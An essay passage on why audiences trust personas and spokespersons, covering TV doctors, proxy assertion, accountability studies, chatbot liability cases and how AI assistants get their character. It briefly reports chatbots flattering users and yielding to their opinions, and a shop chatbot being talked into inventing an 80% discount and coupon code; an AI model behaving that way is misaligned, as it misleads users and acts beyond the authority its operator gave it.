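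If a viewer had followed tips from The Dr. Oz Show at random, the evidence would have supported 46% of the tips she followed. If she had been twice as likely to follow a supported tip as an unsupported one, the figure would have risen to 63%. She could have reached the same figure by following tips from The Doctors at random. For someone who can't assess medical claims, choosing a more reliable persona may be easier than picking out the good advice from a less reliable one.

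### Are audiences gullible or wary?

There is a serious case that people are more careful than this suggests. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber and colleagues argued that people depend so heavily on what others tell them that they must have ways to avoid being misled, or listening would not be worth the risk. They distinguished vigilance towards the source (whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning) from vigilance towards the content (whether a claim fits what the listener already believes). People can be vigilant without being suspicious, just as pedestrians can walk calmly through a crowd because they are watching, with very little effort, for anyone about to bump into them.

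Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, took the argument further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change people's minds unless they already lean toward the message. He also thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

The Yale experiment shows both kinds of vigilance. Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. The table shows the share who said yes.

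| Source | Already agreed with the conclusion | Disagreed or had no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Distrusted | 51.2% | 36.7% |

Students who already agreed with an article were about 20 percentage points less likely to find it justified if it carried a distrusted name instead of a trusted one. When the name was trusted, students who had not already agreed were less likely to find the article justified than those who had, by almost exactly the same amount. The students clearly didn't believe everything they read, but the facts were essentially the same in every version, so neither reaction had much to do with how well the facts supported the conclusion.

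People can be wary without being well calibrated. A reader who rejects everything in Pravda avoids its falsehoods but also misses whatever it gets right. The small average effect of celebrities fits Mercier's account well, but we can't tell from it whether the few people who were persuaded picked the better products.

The evidence on the sleeper effect fits his account better than the effect's reputation suggests. If people routinely absorbed claims from sources they distrusted, we would expect messages from poor sources to become substantially more persuasive over time, but Kumkale and Albarracín found almost no such rise. The findings on sponsorship labels are harder for his account to explain, since people recognised the persuasion attempt and were no less willing to buy. He could reply that they had already allowed for the payment before they saw the label. To check this, researchers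 would need to know what followers had assumed about posts without a label.

The evidence fits a more limited kind of vigilance, in which people respond to signs of reliability that are easy to see. They discount sources with a bad reputation, prefer a tested product to one endorsed by a celebrity, and resist obvious sales pitches. They seem to correct their trust in a persona best when its mistakes are obvious and show up quickly. Someone who follows a persona's cake recipe knows within the hour whether it worked. A supplement for tiredness is much harder to judge, because most tired people eventually feel better whether they take it or not. A viewer who takes it and recovers will credit the programme, and watching more episodes won't correct her.

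Good credentials in a neighbouring subject can make misplaced trust worse. Mehmet Oz, the host of The Dr. Oz Show, had a distinguished career as a heart surgeon, and the most common kind of recommendation on his programme was about diet. A wary viewer who looked him up would have found that his qualifications were genuine, but she would also have had to ask whether they were in nutrition.

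## Does it matter to audiences who answers for a spokesperson's words?

A viewer who can't judge a supplement, or the qualifications of the man recommending it, might still trust his advice if she thinks someone will face consequences for getting it wrong. Reporters seem to reason this way about press secretaries. They quote a press secretary because a government appointed her to speak for it and will have to answer for what she says. They don't expect her to understand nerve gas or budget law, or to believe everything she announces.

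The argument is that a government spokeswoman's words commit the government, which suffers embarrassment, loses votes or pays damages if they turn out to be false. The government therefore has a reason to give her true statements to make, and listeners who understand this have a reason to believe her. Philosophers have studied how one person's words can commit another, and psychologists have studied what speakers lose when they commit themselves and are wrong. There is far less research on whether ordinary listeners think about accountability at all.

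### How a press secretary commits a president

In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) describes a common practice in which one person's act counts as the act of another person or group. For example, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. Similarly, what a spokesperson says counts as a statement by the person or group they represent. In 2017 Barack Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or his White House officials had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen, and a news report treated the denial as Obama's own.

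In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig compares the spokesperson to a rook in chess. A piece of wood is a rook only because the players agree to treat it as one. Similarly, a president's spokesperson has her role because he has authorised her to speak for him, and the audience knows this and understands what the appointment means. Her words then commit him as if he had said them, even if he is asleep when she speaks.

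On Ludwig's account, the spokesperson's own beliefs don't matter. One of Richard Nixon's spokesmen denied that a decision about a Mr Fitzgerald had ever come before the president. Ludwig argues that if the spokesman thought this was false, Nixon, not the spokesman, was responsible for the lie.

Lackey (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about organisations in *Group Assertion*. We normally criticise people for asserting things they have no reason to believe. But a philosophy department's chair does nothing wrong by reporting its hiring plans when she privately thinks the reasons for them are bad, because her job is to report the department's view. If the university challenges the statement, the department has to defend it, and the chair may have to ask her colleagues why they hold the view.

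Ludwig thinks a spokesperson's role depends on people accepting it. Lackey disagrees, and imagines a police chief who appoints a woman, Jane, to speak about a murder investigation in a town so sexist that nobody will listen to her. Lackey says Jane's statements are still the department's, because the chief had the power to appoint her. Ludwig replies that the acceptance comes from the wider legal system, which gives the chief this power. They therefore agree that the department answers for what Jane says, but her listeners don't care, so an organisation can be fully accountable for its spokesperson without gaining any trust as a result.

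### What a principal can disown

Press secretaries usually improvise some of what they say, and Ludwig thinks their employers are committed only to the gist of what they improvise. When Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, claimed in 2017 that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons", people did not take this to be the administration's position.

A spokesperson can also exploit the uncertainty about whose view she is giving. A television interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who was speaking for Trump, whether he believed Obama's denial. Sanders said she didn't believe it herself but couldn't speak for the president. Viewers could easily take her scepticism as Trump's, and he could later say it was only hers.

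Lackey distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue spokesperson speaks on a subject outside her authority, or uses the platform to speak for herself. A bad one speaks within her authority but gets the organisation's view wrong, perhaps because she didn't listen at the board meeting. Suppose a tobacco company's spokesperson announces that smoking causes emphysema. If she is a whistleblower, the statement is hers and the company can disown it, but if she got her instructions wrong, the company has made the statement and must retract it.

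Both spokespersons could use the same words, so listeners might not know whether the company stands behind a statement until it has decided whether to disown it. This weakens the argument for trusting spokespersons, because listeners have to decide now whether to believe the statement, while the company can wait to see how people react. The spokesperson may also be to blame, since *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), by the philosopher Miguel Garcia-Godinez, treats principals and their proxies as each potentially responsible for what they contribute.

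Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account can't distinguish what a group states from what it merely implies, or lying from misleading. The difference matters to anyone relying on a press office, because an organisation that answers only for its explicit statements has an incentive to mislead by implication. General Mills could have done this under the rule that Betty Crocker's claims be literally true of somebody on the staff.

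### What speakers lose by being confidently wrong

A commitment gives listeners a reason to trust a speaker only if the speaker would lose something by breaking it. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that a speaker who sounds confident stakes her reputation on her message. If so, listeners should believe confident speakers more, and punish them more if they are wrong.

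In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and a hesitant one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice turned out to be bad, they came to trust the hesitant one more. Both advisers had been equally wrong, so participants were judging more than accuracy. This was sensible, because the hesitant adviser had given them a useful warning.

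Vullioud and colleagues also found that participants followed both advisers who seemed confident and advisers who seemed competent, but lost more trust in the confident ones after bad advice. This might help explain why people keep trusting a persona with impressive credentials after it makes mistakes. After a bad tip from a television doctor, viewers who believed him because he was a surgeon still have that reason to believe him, while those who relied on how sure he sounded now have reason to doubt his confidence.

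The pattern also appears with witnesses. Sah and colleagues (2013) describe earlier studies of hypothetical eyewitness testimony in which a mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less harm to a hesitant one's.

In experiments reported by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) in *Speaker trustworthiness*, confident speakers who were wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, and confident speakers who were right lost trust if it had been weak. As an example of a good excuse for being wrong, they describe a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. People were judging how the speaker had reached the answer, which is often a better guide to the speaker's next answer than one success or failure.

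But a spokesperson's audience rarely sees the evidence. When a press secretary is confidently wrong, reporters can't tell from the briefing whether the secretary misread a careful report or correctly read a careless one.

The advisers in these experiments also spoke for themselves, so the person who chose to sound sure was the one who lost trust. An organisation can choose its spokesperson's words, leave her to be embarrassed when they prove wrong, and then replace her with someone who has no record of mistakes. To test whether this restores trust, researchers could have one spokesperson give confident bad advice and then introduce a second from the same organisation. If trust recovered completely with the second spokesperson, the organisation would have avoided almost all the consequences of being wrong.

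Pozzi and Mazzarella note that gestures and facial expressions commit a speaker less than words such as "I'm certain", because they are vaguer. A calm manner might therefore be another way for a persona to seem confident and persuade people without giving them much to complain about later.

### The chief executive and the hired voice

*How Spokesperson Rank and Selected Media Channels Impact Perceptions in Crisis Communication* (Lee, Kim and Wertz, 2014) reports an experiment on who should speak for a company after something goes wrong. American students read a news story about a fictional frozen food company whose dirty production line had given 46 people *E. coli* poisoning. They then read a statement from the company that expressed sympathy and promised corrective action and full compensation. The statement came from either the chief executive or the communication director, with the same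 photograph for both.

Students in an experiment blamed a company less when its statement came from the chief executive. They also blamed it less when the statement appeared on a blog instead of on the company website or in a newspaper. The experiment had 171 participants in seven groups, about 24 in each, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The result is weaker evidence that audiences care about accountability than it looks. On Ludwig's account, a chief executive and a communication director commit the same company if both are authorised to speak for it. If students had cared only whether the company stood behind the promise of compensation, the speaker's rank should have made no difference. They may have doubted that a communication director could promise anything, or been impressed by the chief executive's status.

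It's also hard to see why the speaker's job title should change anyone's view of what caused the outbreak. Students had already read in the news story that the company's production line was to blame. A chief executive is better placed than a communication director to get the line cleaned, so students could reasonably have expected the company to behave better in future if the chief executive spoke. But the same pizza and lasagna had poisoned the people in the story, whoever spoke for the company.

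*A Matter for the Boss?* (Denner, Viererbl and Koch, 2019) compared statements from an organisation's leader, from a spokesperson and from no named individual. In two experiments, people found the leader's statement most appropriate and the one with no named speaker least appropriate. Statements from a named individual also left people with a better image of the organisation. An unsigned statement on a company's own website can commit the company just as much, so people seem to want a person to speak even when this doesn't change who has to pay.

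Another experiment found much less benefit from choosing the right speaker. In *Convergence of crisis response strategy and source credibility*, Tkalac Verčič, Verčič and Coombs varied both the speaker and the response of an imaginary organisation. An apology improved the reputation of the organisation and the speaker, but the choice of speaker mattered little. Since an apology normally accepts responsibility, this is arguably better evidence than the studies of chief executives that audiences value accountability. But people may simply prefer apologetic companies to defensive ones.

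Audiences can find an independent speaker more credible than a senior one. Sallot and Howes (2013), in *Company spokesperson vs. customer testimonial*, ran an experiment with 514 participants and found partial support for the idea that a quoted customer is more credible online than a company executive. The customer can't commit the company to anything, but she has less reason to flatter its products, and readers may care more about that than about whom they could hold legally responsible.

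### Whom people see behind a machine

People at least know which government a press secretary works for, but it's less obvious whom they have in mind when a computer gives them a wrong answer.

S. Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass studied an early version of this question in *Source Orientation in Human-Computer Interaction* (2000). Participants in two experiments used computers under identical conditions. Half were told to think of themselves as dealing with the computer, and the others believed they were dealing with a programmer or, in the second experiment, with another person over a network. If people normally treat a computer as a channel for its programmer, reminding them of the programmer should make no difference. The groups responded differently, so Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer itself.

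This historical evidence is about much simpler software and concerns social responses more than blame. Someone who swears at a vending machine may still hold the company responsible and ask it for a refund.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people more directly about modern chatbots. Participants rated how much control and responsibility chatbots have for their actions and the consequences. The average rating was only 2.53 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then sorted participants' explanations of their ratings.

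| Explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| A chatbot is just programmed code | 39.49% |
| Humans create and control it, or are responsible for checking it | 30.77% |
| It is a machine without consciousness | 30.26% |
| It should be more capable or have more control | 2.56% |
| It could do harm | 1.54% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some explanations must have been counted in more than one group. They exactly match 77, 60, 59, 5 and 3 people out of 195, the number the researchers recruited, but the main analysis included only 162.

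The 31% figure doesn't measure how many people hold AI companies responsible. The humans in that group of explanations include users as well as developers, so the share of people who had a company in mind was probably smaller. But the question was about the chatbot's responsibility, and participants didn't have to say who else was responsible. Someone can call a product "just a machine" and still hold its seller responsible for it. Not everyone thought of the people behind the chatbot unprompted, but many more participants might have blamed the company if the researchers had asked about it.

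The main part of the study tested apologies. Participants saw a chatbot get a reservation time wrong, give sexist career advice or invent an academic reference. They then chose between pairs of apologies of three kinds: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the mistake and an expression of sympathy. They generally preferred explanations, but favoured sympathy after the sexist advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference.

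Each apology came from the chatbot alone and didn't mention the company that made the chatbot. Ashktorab and colleagues based the apologies on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which includes having the standing to accept blame and committing to reform. A company can do both, but *Beyond bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots lack the moral agency that makes apologies matter.

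An explanation can be useful even if nobody takes the blame. The chatbot that invented a reference explained that it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. A user who understood this would know to check the next reference herself. Participants also said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after either of the other errors. That seems reasonable, since a time zone error gives less reason to doubt a chatbot's other answers than an invented source does.

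Companies may receive less blame for harm caused by a machine than for harm caused by an employee. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of discrimination against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. The main reason was that they didn't think an algorithm had prejudiced motives.

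People might divide blame differently when a chatbot gives a false answer, since users often see a mistake as a product defect and don't need to find a motive. Still, the hiring studies give reason to doubt that people automatically blame a company for whatever its software does. Neuro-sama's fans did worry about her developer, but he appeared beside her on screen every week.

Having a company answer for a machine's words doesn't remove people's doubts about the machine either. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a study in which people found human-written crisis messages more credible than AI-written ones, and better for the company's reputation. The company is answerable for its statement in both cases, so people apparently also cared about who or what had written it.

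### When nobody meant to say it

Chatbots are also a problem for the philosophical accounts. Lackey holds that a spokesperson has to intend to convey the information. She considers a committee whose three members each enter information into an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion that none of them has seen. Strictly speaking, she says, the committee hasn't asserted the conclusion, because nobody intended to convey it. Readers learn it from the system, not from the committee.

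A company's chatbot may tell a customer something that no employee has thought or approved. If the chatbot has no intentions of its own, then on Lackey's account the company has not asserted it, even if the website looks official.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against treating a chatbot as the company's proxy. If a listener challenges an assertion, somebody owes her a defence of it, and the paper argues that proxy accounts fail to identify who. Responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which raises the question of whether chatbots really speak at all.

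### How the law supplies someone to answer

A customer who has lost money needs compensation, and a court can often order it without deciding whether a chatbot can make an assertion. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The correct policy, given on another page of the website, was that the airline did not grant the reduced fare after travel.

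Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

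American lawyers have looked for a similar result in the law of agency. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a person with no real authority can bind a company if the company's behaviour leads others to reasonably think she has it. A chatbot isn't legally a person, so it can't formally be an agent, but the firm thinks the doctrine is an intuitive fit.

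The word "reasonably" matters here. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, describes a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a shop's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, which the shop's system rejected. The customer placed a large order anyway, paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

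In Lackey's terms, Air Canada's chatbot resembled a bad spokesperson, because the airline had deployed it to answer questions about fares and it answered one wrongly. The shop's chatbot was more like a rogue spokesperson, because it had no authority to negotiate. But apparent authority depends on what the customer could reasonably believe, and someone who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot may struggle to claim she thought the owner had agreed.

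It is less clear who should answer for a general chat assistant that gives medical or legal advice, because its developer isn't selling the service the advice is about. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* argues that we should treat such chatbots as agents of the companies that provide them. Those companies would have to ensure that answers to consequential questions aren't dangerous, or stop their chatbots from answering. This is a proposal, and the Air Canada decision doesn't go nearly so far.

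Regulators have approached the matter from several directions. The table includes the rules most relevant to personas.

| Rule | What it asks for | Who has to answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides | Honest endorsements, with paid connections disclosed | The advertiser, and sometimes the endorser | Guidance, revised in 2023, on applying the law against deceptive advertising |
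| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Reasonable care over a chatbot's accuracy | The company using the chatbot | A small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts |
| California's AB 489 | No suggestion that an AI's health advice comes from a licensed professional | The AI's developer or the business using it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | The AI system's provider | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |

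The endorsement guides come closest to Ludwig's account of a spokesperson. An advertiser may not use an endorser to make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. The 2023 revision also covers endorsers who only appear to be people, so a company can't avoid the rule by having a virtual influencer make its claims. An endorser doesn't have to say anything, since a picture or a tag can be enough. This closes a loophole, because celebrities in advertising experiments were more persuasive when they kept quiet.

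California's rule concerns AI personas that use titles implying accountability. A nurse has passed examinations and can lose her licence, so patients can infer from her title that she has some expertise and that somebody can punish her for misusing it. An AI called "Nurse Amy" has no licence to lose. Banning the title stops patients from relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, but it doesn't improve the advice or give them anyone to complain to.

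The European disclosure duty deals with a different confusion by requiring that users be told the words come from a machine. In Goffman's terms, a user learns something about the animator and the author but nothing about the principal, so she could understand the notice perfectly and still not know who would correct a wrong answer. The notice might also make her trust good answers less, as AI labels did in the experiments on health posts.

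### Does accountability work, and does anyone notice?

The case for trusting a spokesperson combines the claim that sources become more reliable when somebody has to answer for what they say with the claim that audiences notice whether anybody does. These claims need different evidence.

There is decent evidence that accountability can improve judgment, but only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinions they didn't know. They tended to say what the audience wanted to hear if they knew what that was, and to defend any decision they had already made. Both of these problems can affect a press secretary who explains last week's policy to her party's supporters.

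Accountability also does little when mistakes are hard to trace. Everyone knew who presented The Dr. Oz Show, but much of its advice had no good evidence behind it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and knew the price difference to the cent, but a viewer who spent the same amount on a useless supplement would have had trouble showing that it had failed, let alone that anyone owed her money.

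A company that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes can add disclaimers or make the answers vaguer instead of making them more accurate. So *Moffatt* gives companies a reason to improve their chatbots, but it isn't evidence that they have.

The evidence that audiences notice accountability is weaker and mostly indirect. People punish confident advisers who turn out to be wrong, but those advisers spoke for themselves. Audiences often prefer a chief executive to a hired spokesperson, although what either says commits the company. Fewer than a third of the explanations in the chatbot study mentioned the humans involved. Many housewives who knew of Betty Crocker apparently couldn't name the company behind her, and there is no sign in her correspondence that this put people off.

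None of these studies compares trust in the same statement with and without somebody to answer for it. Researchers could test this directly by giving people advice from a chat assistant, telling half of them that the company will compensate anyone harmed by a mistake and the other half that it accepts no responsibility. They would also need to vary how accurate the advice was. If the promise of compensation made people follow bad advice as readily as good advice, it would have increased their trust without making it better calibrated.

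## How does a chat assistant differ from a persona run by people?

If a company promised to pay for its chat assistant's mistakes, it would be taking responsibility for sentences that none of its employees had written or read. General Mills was responsible for Betty Crocker's letters too, but someone had drafted each one, even if it was a form letter sent thousands of times. An assistant's developer instead describes a character and trains a model to write the replies.

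### How an assistant gets its character

Developers first train a language model to continue text in almost any voice, whether a rude landlord's or a patient teacher's.

Developers then train the model further on text laid out as conversations. OpenAI designs its models to play only one participant, called the assistant, according to a since-replaced version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Developers also train for particular traits. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, for curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, while OpenAI's document has covered empathy and "rational optimism" as well as safety limits.

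The rest of the character comes from instructions the model receives when someone uses it. These can come from OpenAI, a business that builds a product on the model, and the user. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's fixed rules outrank the business's instructions, which outrank the user's. Many style defaults rank below all of these, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate can get swearing, though the fixed rules still forbid helping her make a bomb.

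Users may not know that the other instructions exist. A business can even insert earlier lines attributed to the assistant that the model never produced. So when an airline's assistant gives a strange answer, the cause could be the model's training, a hidden instruction or something the customer typed, and the customer usually can't tell which.

### Rules for a model and rules for a copywriter

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic had replaced its own document, which it calls a constitution, that January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes this as a move from a simple list of rules towards guidance on how the model should reason.

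OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches seem to be diverging. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the old and new versions, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI still writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He objects that OpenAI cut "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were matters of style.

The table sets these documents beside the policy that General Mills gave Betty Crocker's copywriters. The right-hand column mostly follows OpenAI.

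| Matter | Betty Crocker's writers | Chat assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Always a dignified gentlewoman | Largely up to the user |
| Closeness | Friendly but not intimate | Tests for emotional reliance, and special rules for teenagers |
| Subjects | Home economics only | Almost anything, apart from prohibited uses |
| Truth | Literally true of a current staff member | Truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of |
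| Readers of the rules | The company's own writers | Anyone |

OpenAI leaves its model's manner less fixed than General Mills left Betty Crocker's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style in early 2025 as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version of the spec drops most detailed style rules and leaves more to users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Two people may therefore know rather different characters under the same name.

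The old rule about truth would not work for an assistant. A copywriter could have Betty recommend sour milk because a home economist had baked with it, but when a model writes "I find that sour milk works well", there is no such person behind the claim. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's rule, under which the model should convey how uncertain it is as well as tell the literal truth.

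General Mills could correct a clerk who broke the rules, but getting a model to follow them is less straightforward. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to have the Spec describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and gives several reasons why they fall short. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A trainee clerk would make a similar mistake if she learned from happy customers' letters to open every reply with congratulations, and then congratulated someone with food poisoning.

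### Six differences that could change trust

An assistant answers each person's own question, which should increase trust, and some of that increase is deserved. The woman with the sinking cakes can mention that her oven is old, ask why baking powder matters and object if the explanation makes no sense. But a reply can fit her question and still be wrong. She may also steer the model towards the answer she hoped for, because its replies can be influenced by the opinions she expresses. Constantin notes growing criticism of chatbots for flattering their users, and OpenAI now instructs its models not to give people the answer they seem to want. If that instruction doesn't fully work, people will increase their reliance on assistants by more than the improvement in reliability justifies.

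Memory should also increase trust. An assistant that has stored a user's nut allergy can give her safer recipes than a stranger could, so it is sensible for her to rely on it more for dinner. The stored allergy doesn't improve its general advice about antibiotics, though she may feel that it knows her. OpenAI wants its models to use remembered facts without overgeneralising from them or letting them override the details of a request. Mowshowitz adds that the model should work them in silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversation more pleasant, but a user who can't see that an old remark shaped an answer can't correct it if the remark is out of date. She may also overestimate how much the model remembers. OpenAI warned in the 2025 version that very long conversations are cut down and that the user may not know what was lost.

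The range of subjects an assistant covers is probably the biggest reason that users' trust in it may not match its reliability. An assistant answers questions about cakes and fevers in the same window and the same tone, so a user who has checked fifty recipes may trust it just as much on a medical question she can't check. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a new section of the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The section makes the assistant responsible for telling users where its limits are, whereas General Mills refused to let its persona go beyond them.

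No person plays the part of a chat assistant. This should reduce trust where a human's experience or sincerity matters, as with a restaurant recommendation or a condolence note. There is also no staff whose qualifications users could look up, as there was for Betty Crocker's readers. On the other hand, users don't have to worry that a performer is underpaid or that a copywriter is trying to earn a bonus. The company still has its own interests, but OpenAI has promised to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time spent to no purpose. A user who believes this promise has some reason to trust the replies more.

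One model can also appear under many names. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), Leonardo Borges describes building an agent called Liv on Anthropic's Claude and giving it an avatar, a phone number and a place in his friends' group chats. One friend, evidently hurt, asked why Liv hadn't reacted to a photograph of her baby. Borges and Gill argue that the same model can feel like a tool in one setting and like somebody in another, even though its abilities haven't changed. If they are right, a new name can raise or lower trust without any change in reliability.

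Giving one model many names also makes second opinions misleading. Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if both names belong to one model that gives the same answer twice, that answer is still right only 80% of the time. A user who doesn't know this would reasonably feel more confident after hearing the same answer from both.

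No staff member approves each answer a chat assistant gives. Dozens of people have written parts of OpenAI's Model Spec, and legal and communications staff comment on it much as General Mills's lawyers did on Betty, but they approve rules and test results. A single answer therefore deserves less trust than a letter an expert has checked, especially when a mistake would be serious. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, 65–80% fewer replies to people in distress fell short of its standards. That still leaves 20–35% of the earlier number, and a person in distress can't tell whether the reply she gets is one of them.

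### The argument over "parasocial"

Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, and its definition covers bonds with artificial intelligence as well as with celebrities and fictional characters. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Jaime Banks (2026) argues that the word doesn't fit AI. Horton and Wohl coined it for a one-sided encounter that the performer controls and that can't develop mutually. A newsreader says the same thing however a viewer responds, whereas an AI agent and its user each respond to what the other has written.

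Banks takes this mutual dependence to be the core of reciprocity. Neither party has to be human, mean what it says or contribute as much as the other. Most conversational agents can't avoid reciprocating, since even a refusal is a reply. The messages exist, so the user isn't imagining the exchange. Many agents adapt to their users, and users spend effort on them and feel obligations towards them. Banks concludes that these relations are social.

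Banks admits that her definition of reciprocity is minimal, and it may be too easy to satisfy. An automated phone menu takes turns with a caller, each turn depending on the last, and hardly anyone would call that a relationship. Banks could answer that the agents she has in mind also keep a continuous identity, which a phone menu doesn't. But then mutual dependence is enough to rule out the word "parasocial" without being enough to justify "social".

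Banks considers the objection that the relationship is too unequal to be reciprocal because an agent can't choose to withhold a reply. She answers that children can't walk away from their parents either, and that friends often differ greatly in power. This is a fair reply, but parents and children both have something to lose if the relationship goes wrong, and researchers have not shown that an assistant does. This is the inequality that matters for trust, because a speaker with something to lose has a reason to be careful.

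Critics might also say that the bond rests on a fiction, because users mistake an engineered product for an independent being with feelings. Banks grants that this is partly fair, since companies design agents just as studios design characters. But she points to research in which even people with intimate attachments to an agent know it's a machine and allow for that, for example by treating glitches as part of its personality. She adds that nobody can look directly into another mind, human or otherwise. The research is a better answer to the critics than this philosophical point. Even so, a user can know she is talking to a machine without knowing that a shop has instructed it to recommend the shop's own flour.

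The remaining objection is that users project feelings onto something that can't return them. Banks replies that people do this with their dogs, and we call those relationships social. If projection were enough to make a relationship parasocial, nearly all relationships would be. But the comparison with dogs has a weakness, because an owner who misjudges her dog's mood may get bitten and realize her mistake. A language model has learned from human writing how a sympathetic friend talks, so its replies will tend to match what the user projects onto it, whether or not the user is right.

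Banks also thinks the word does harm. Measures designed for broadcasting leave out things that happen only when both sides respond, such as setting boundaries or repairing trust, and the label suggests that users' experiences are unreal. She cites a Wisconsin lawmaker who used it when arguing for possible restrictions on chatbots. A word can carry a stigma and still be accurate, so the stigma is a reason to use it carefully, but her case for dropping it depends on the point about structure.

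Borges and Gill keep the word "parasocial". They see an agent's replies as an extension of what Horton and Wohl described, because the user still grants social standing to a system that, in their view, can't grant it back. They also report that Liu's 2025 review of research on whether human–AI interaction is parasocial warned against applying the concept uncritically, since chatbots respond and adapt far more than a television performer can. But Liu's main concern was that this responsiveness would lead researchers to describe the exchanges as more reciprocal and social than they are. Banks and Liu therefore agree that the concept is being stretched, but they worry about opposite mistakes.

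### What remains if we drop the word

The disagreement is partly about which kind of one-sidedness matters. Banks is right that information now flows both ways, so researchers can't assume that findings about television viewers apply to people who use assistants. But obligations and control over the terms of the relationship are still mainly one-sided. Horton and Wohl's viewers could only switch the program off. A user can change an assistant's tone, name and most of its habits, but not the rules its developer has fixed.

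The same questionnaire score can mean different things for a chatbot and for a persona run by people. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting relationships. One of its measures is how far people feel that they and the other party are aware of each other. A viewer who feels this about a newsreader is mistaken, while a user who feels it about a chatbot is at least right that its replies take account of what she writes. Comparing the two scores directly would therefore treat a mistaken feeling and a partly accurate one as equivalent.

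Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these people talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it moved closer to their views of their own companions. This suggests that people carry expectations from one AI persona to another, even when the new one has given them little reason to. But the participants already used companions, and people who don't might have judged the new chatbot more on its merits.

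The bond is real whatever we call it, and how it affects judgment is a real question. Unlike a television audience, a user can cross-examine a chat assistant. Arguing with it will improve her calibration if it keeps correct answers when she objects and gives up wrong ones. If it always gives way, she will become more confident without being better informed.

### Do people treat computers as people?

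In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply ordinary social habits to computers, even without a persona and without believing that the machine is a person. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors".

In one experiment, a computer taught 22 people facts about American popular culture, tested them and told them it had done a good job. Participants who evaluated the computer on that same machine rated it more favorably than those who used another machine across the room or a paper form. They seemed to avoid being rude to it directly. Afterwards they denied this, and participants in this line of research generally insisted that they would never respond socially to a computer.

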